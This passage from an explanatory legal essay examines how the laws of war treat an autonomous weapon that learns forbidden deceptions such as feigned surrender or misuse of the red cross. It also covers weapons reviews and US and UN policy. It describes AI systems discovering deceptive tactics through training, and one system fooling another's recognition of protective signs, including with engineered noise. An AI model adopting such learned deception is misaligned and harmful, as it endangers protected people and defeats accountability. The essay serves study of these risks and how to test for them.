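Under the court's statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their control, even crimes they did not order, if they should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. "Should have known" is close to negligence, but the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. The vehicle cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent, so states or courts would have to extend the doctrine to cover machines.

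### Which rules depend on intention

The treaty's rules differ in how much they require of a human mind, so similar tactics can have different legal results.

| Tactic | What Additional Protocol I requires | If no human intended it |
|---|---|---|
| A false surrender that kills, injures or captures | Intent to betray (article 37) | Probably not perfidy |
| Misuse of a white flag | Deliberate misuse (article 38) | Probably not a breach of this rule |
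| Misuse of the red cross | Improper use (article 38) | A breach, on Kwik and Wiese's reading |
| A missile launcher parked beside a school | Use of civilians to gain immunity from attack (article 51) | Probably not shielding, but possibly a breach of article 58 |

Article 58 requires the parties to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. This duty applies whether or not anyone intended to use civilians as a shield, so an army may have to move the launcher even if nobody can establish why the policy put it there.

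Kwik and Wiese call their conclusion about the emblem an initial assessment, and the authority they quote does not quite establish it. Under that authority, improper use is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated", which covers a disguise that fools nobody but does not directly cover one that nobody knew about. The wording of article 38 supports them better. It forbids "improper use" of the red cross but only "deliberate" misuse of the flag of truce and certain other signs, which suggests that the drafters mentioned intention where they wanted to require it.

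On this reading, a weapon that learns to misuse the red cross puts its state in breach immediately, while one that learns to misuse the white flag may not. Soldiers who hold fire could die the same way in either case. The difference comes from treaty language written for people, who cannot easily raise a white flag without knowing it.

### State responsibility and individual guilt

A state can breach international law without any person committing a crime. Under the UN International Law Commission's *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and violates one of its obligations, with no general requirement of fault. Soldiers' conduct on duty counts as the state's even when they exceed their orders, so a state would struggle to deny responsibility for a weapon its soldiers deployed merely because the weapon did something unexpected.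 The state would have to stop the violation and repair the harm, for example by paying compensation.

State responsibility largely closes the gap for misuse of the red cross. The state answers for the breach, while a criminal court would still need a guilty person and, under the International Criminal Court's statute, a resulting death or serious injury. State responsibility does less for the vehicle's false surrender. The rule against perfidy requires intent to betray, so a state could argue that it never broke the rule if none of its officials had that intent.

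### AI-to-AI perfidy

White, Kwik and Velenczei set out in Articles of War what they call AI-to-AI perfidy, in which one system fools another. Their definition has four parts:

1. A system simulates a sign of protected status, such as a medical convoy's transponder code.
2. Its designers or operators aim the deception at the way the enemy's system recognizes protected status.
3. The enemy's system responds as the law requires, for instance by withholding fire.
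4. The attacker exploits that response to harm people.

The third part rests on their functional test, under which a machine relies on a sign if the sign makes it withhold an otherwise lawful attack. They base the test on the purpose of the ban on perfidy, which is to keep protective signals dependable. Without the test, an army could escape the ban simply because its enemy had replaced a sentry with software.

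The functional reading also covers deceptions that no human would notice. An attacker could broadcast what sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's classifier report a medical convoy. White and colleagues think this still involves the essential wrong if the attacker engineered the noise for that purpose, even though no one displayed a recognizable emblem. They acknowledge that perfidy then becomes harder to distinguish from lawful electronic warfare.

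White and colleagues limit the definition to deception that humans plan, so they leave open what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply to people who deploy a system that can discover deceptive tactics.

Intent could also be treated functionally. If a machine can rely on a sign without believing anything, perhaps it can betray that reliance without intending anything in the human sense. The comparison suggested for launchers beside schools could provide evidence. If the vehicle stopped feigning surrender when retrained against enemies who ignore it, the restraint of the enemies in its original training would explain the tactic, much as a person's intention would. A court could use that finding to hold the state responsible without convicting anyone. But article 37 uses the word "intent", and judges may be unwilling to infer intent from a training log. States that wanted this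 result would do better to write it into a new rule.

### When a state blames the learning process

The narrow definition gives states an excuse. White and colleagues warn that a state might call a planned deception an unforeseen by-product of learning. They expect that checking such a claim would require forensic access to the system, technical knowledge of what it can do, and information about earlier design choices. The accused state normally controls all three.

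International courts have sometimes dealt with evidence that only one side holds. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), brought after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a victim may rely more freely on inference when another state exclusively controls the territory where the harm occurred. If a court treated training records similarly, it could draw conclusions from a state's refusal to produce them.

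With access, investigators could look for signs of planning. A bonus for misleading others about one's role, like the one in Rescue the General, would be strong evidence, as would demonstrations of false surrender in the training data or messages showing that someone knew why the chosen policy won. A simulated enemy that respects white flags would prove little, because honest developers need one too. Investigators could also repeat the training with the original code. If false surrenders appeared in several runs without any special reward, the state's account would be more believable, but its failure to notice them would be harder to excuse.

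### What a weapons review would have to show

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. A review of a conventional shell can examine what it does on impact. For a learning system, reviewers would also need to know what the training encouraged and what happened when an opportunity to cheat arose. A useful file would contain at least the following:

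- *The objective and its limits.* This includes the reward, the penalties, the action mask and the reasons for each.
- *Every available signal and position.* The list should include ordinary movements and messages that an enemy could take for a sign of protected status.
- *Tests against different enemies.* Some should honour protective signs and some should ignore them.
- *The number of trials.* To show that violations are probably rarer than one in 100,000 missions, testers would need about 300,000 simulated missions without any.
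- *The exact version tested.* A policy that keeps learning, or moves to different hardware, may no longer behave as it did in the review.

Field records would have to continue where the file stops. A weapon's log should store the weapon's current plan with each signal it sends and note every intervention by a filter or a person, to avoid the uncertainty that surrounds CICERO's promises. A weapon that makes 50 control decisions a second makes 360,000 in a two-hour mission, so investigators would also need a way to search the log for protective signs followed by an attack.

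Such a file can give honest developers a reasonable defence if it shows that they tested for false surrender in a large and varied set of missions and found none. If developers never ran such tests, the omission is evidence against them.

### Current American policy

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I or a member of the International Criminal Court. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that it also requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate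 care and follow the law of war. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023.

One of the directive's central concepts may not cover the vehicle's false surrender. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. The vehicle shot the soldiers its operators wanted to defeat, so by that definition the engagement was intended, even though the operators did not intend the false surrender. A revised directive could add a category for attacks on the intended target by a forbidden means.

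The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable as AI develops, but that passage is about Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not the conduct of war.

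Senior officials oversee the development, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons, but outsiders can see little of this oversight. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so it is hard to know whether anyone has tested one for learned perfidy.

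Other American policies favour speed. A memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A gun that only shoots down drones has few ways to feign surrender, so ten days may be enough to review it. The same deadline would be risky for a system that manoeuvres and communicates, unless its developers had already run the long tests.

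Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. If practice moves towards monitoring, the human monitor will be the easiest person to blame for a false surrender, even if they had only seconds to recognize it. It would be fairer to also hold responsible the officials who had months to examine the policy.

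The Pentagon also wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly. The command could also collect incident logs from every service, which would make it harder for one unit to claim it did not know about a tactic that another had already seen.

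### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

International negotiators have postponed deciding whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, held their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

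About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* says this effort fell short. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

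The details of the eventual text could matter a great deal when a weapon discovers a forbidden tactic. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants at a meeting early in 2026 wanted negotiators to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A traceability rule could require the logs that investigators would need when a state blames the learning process.

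The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. This would shift attention from establishing someone's intent after a killing to examining what the developer could demonstrate before deployment. Negotiators would then have to decide how much testing, and against what kinds of enemy, a learning system needs before it counts as predictable.
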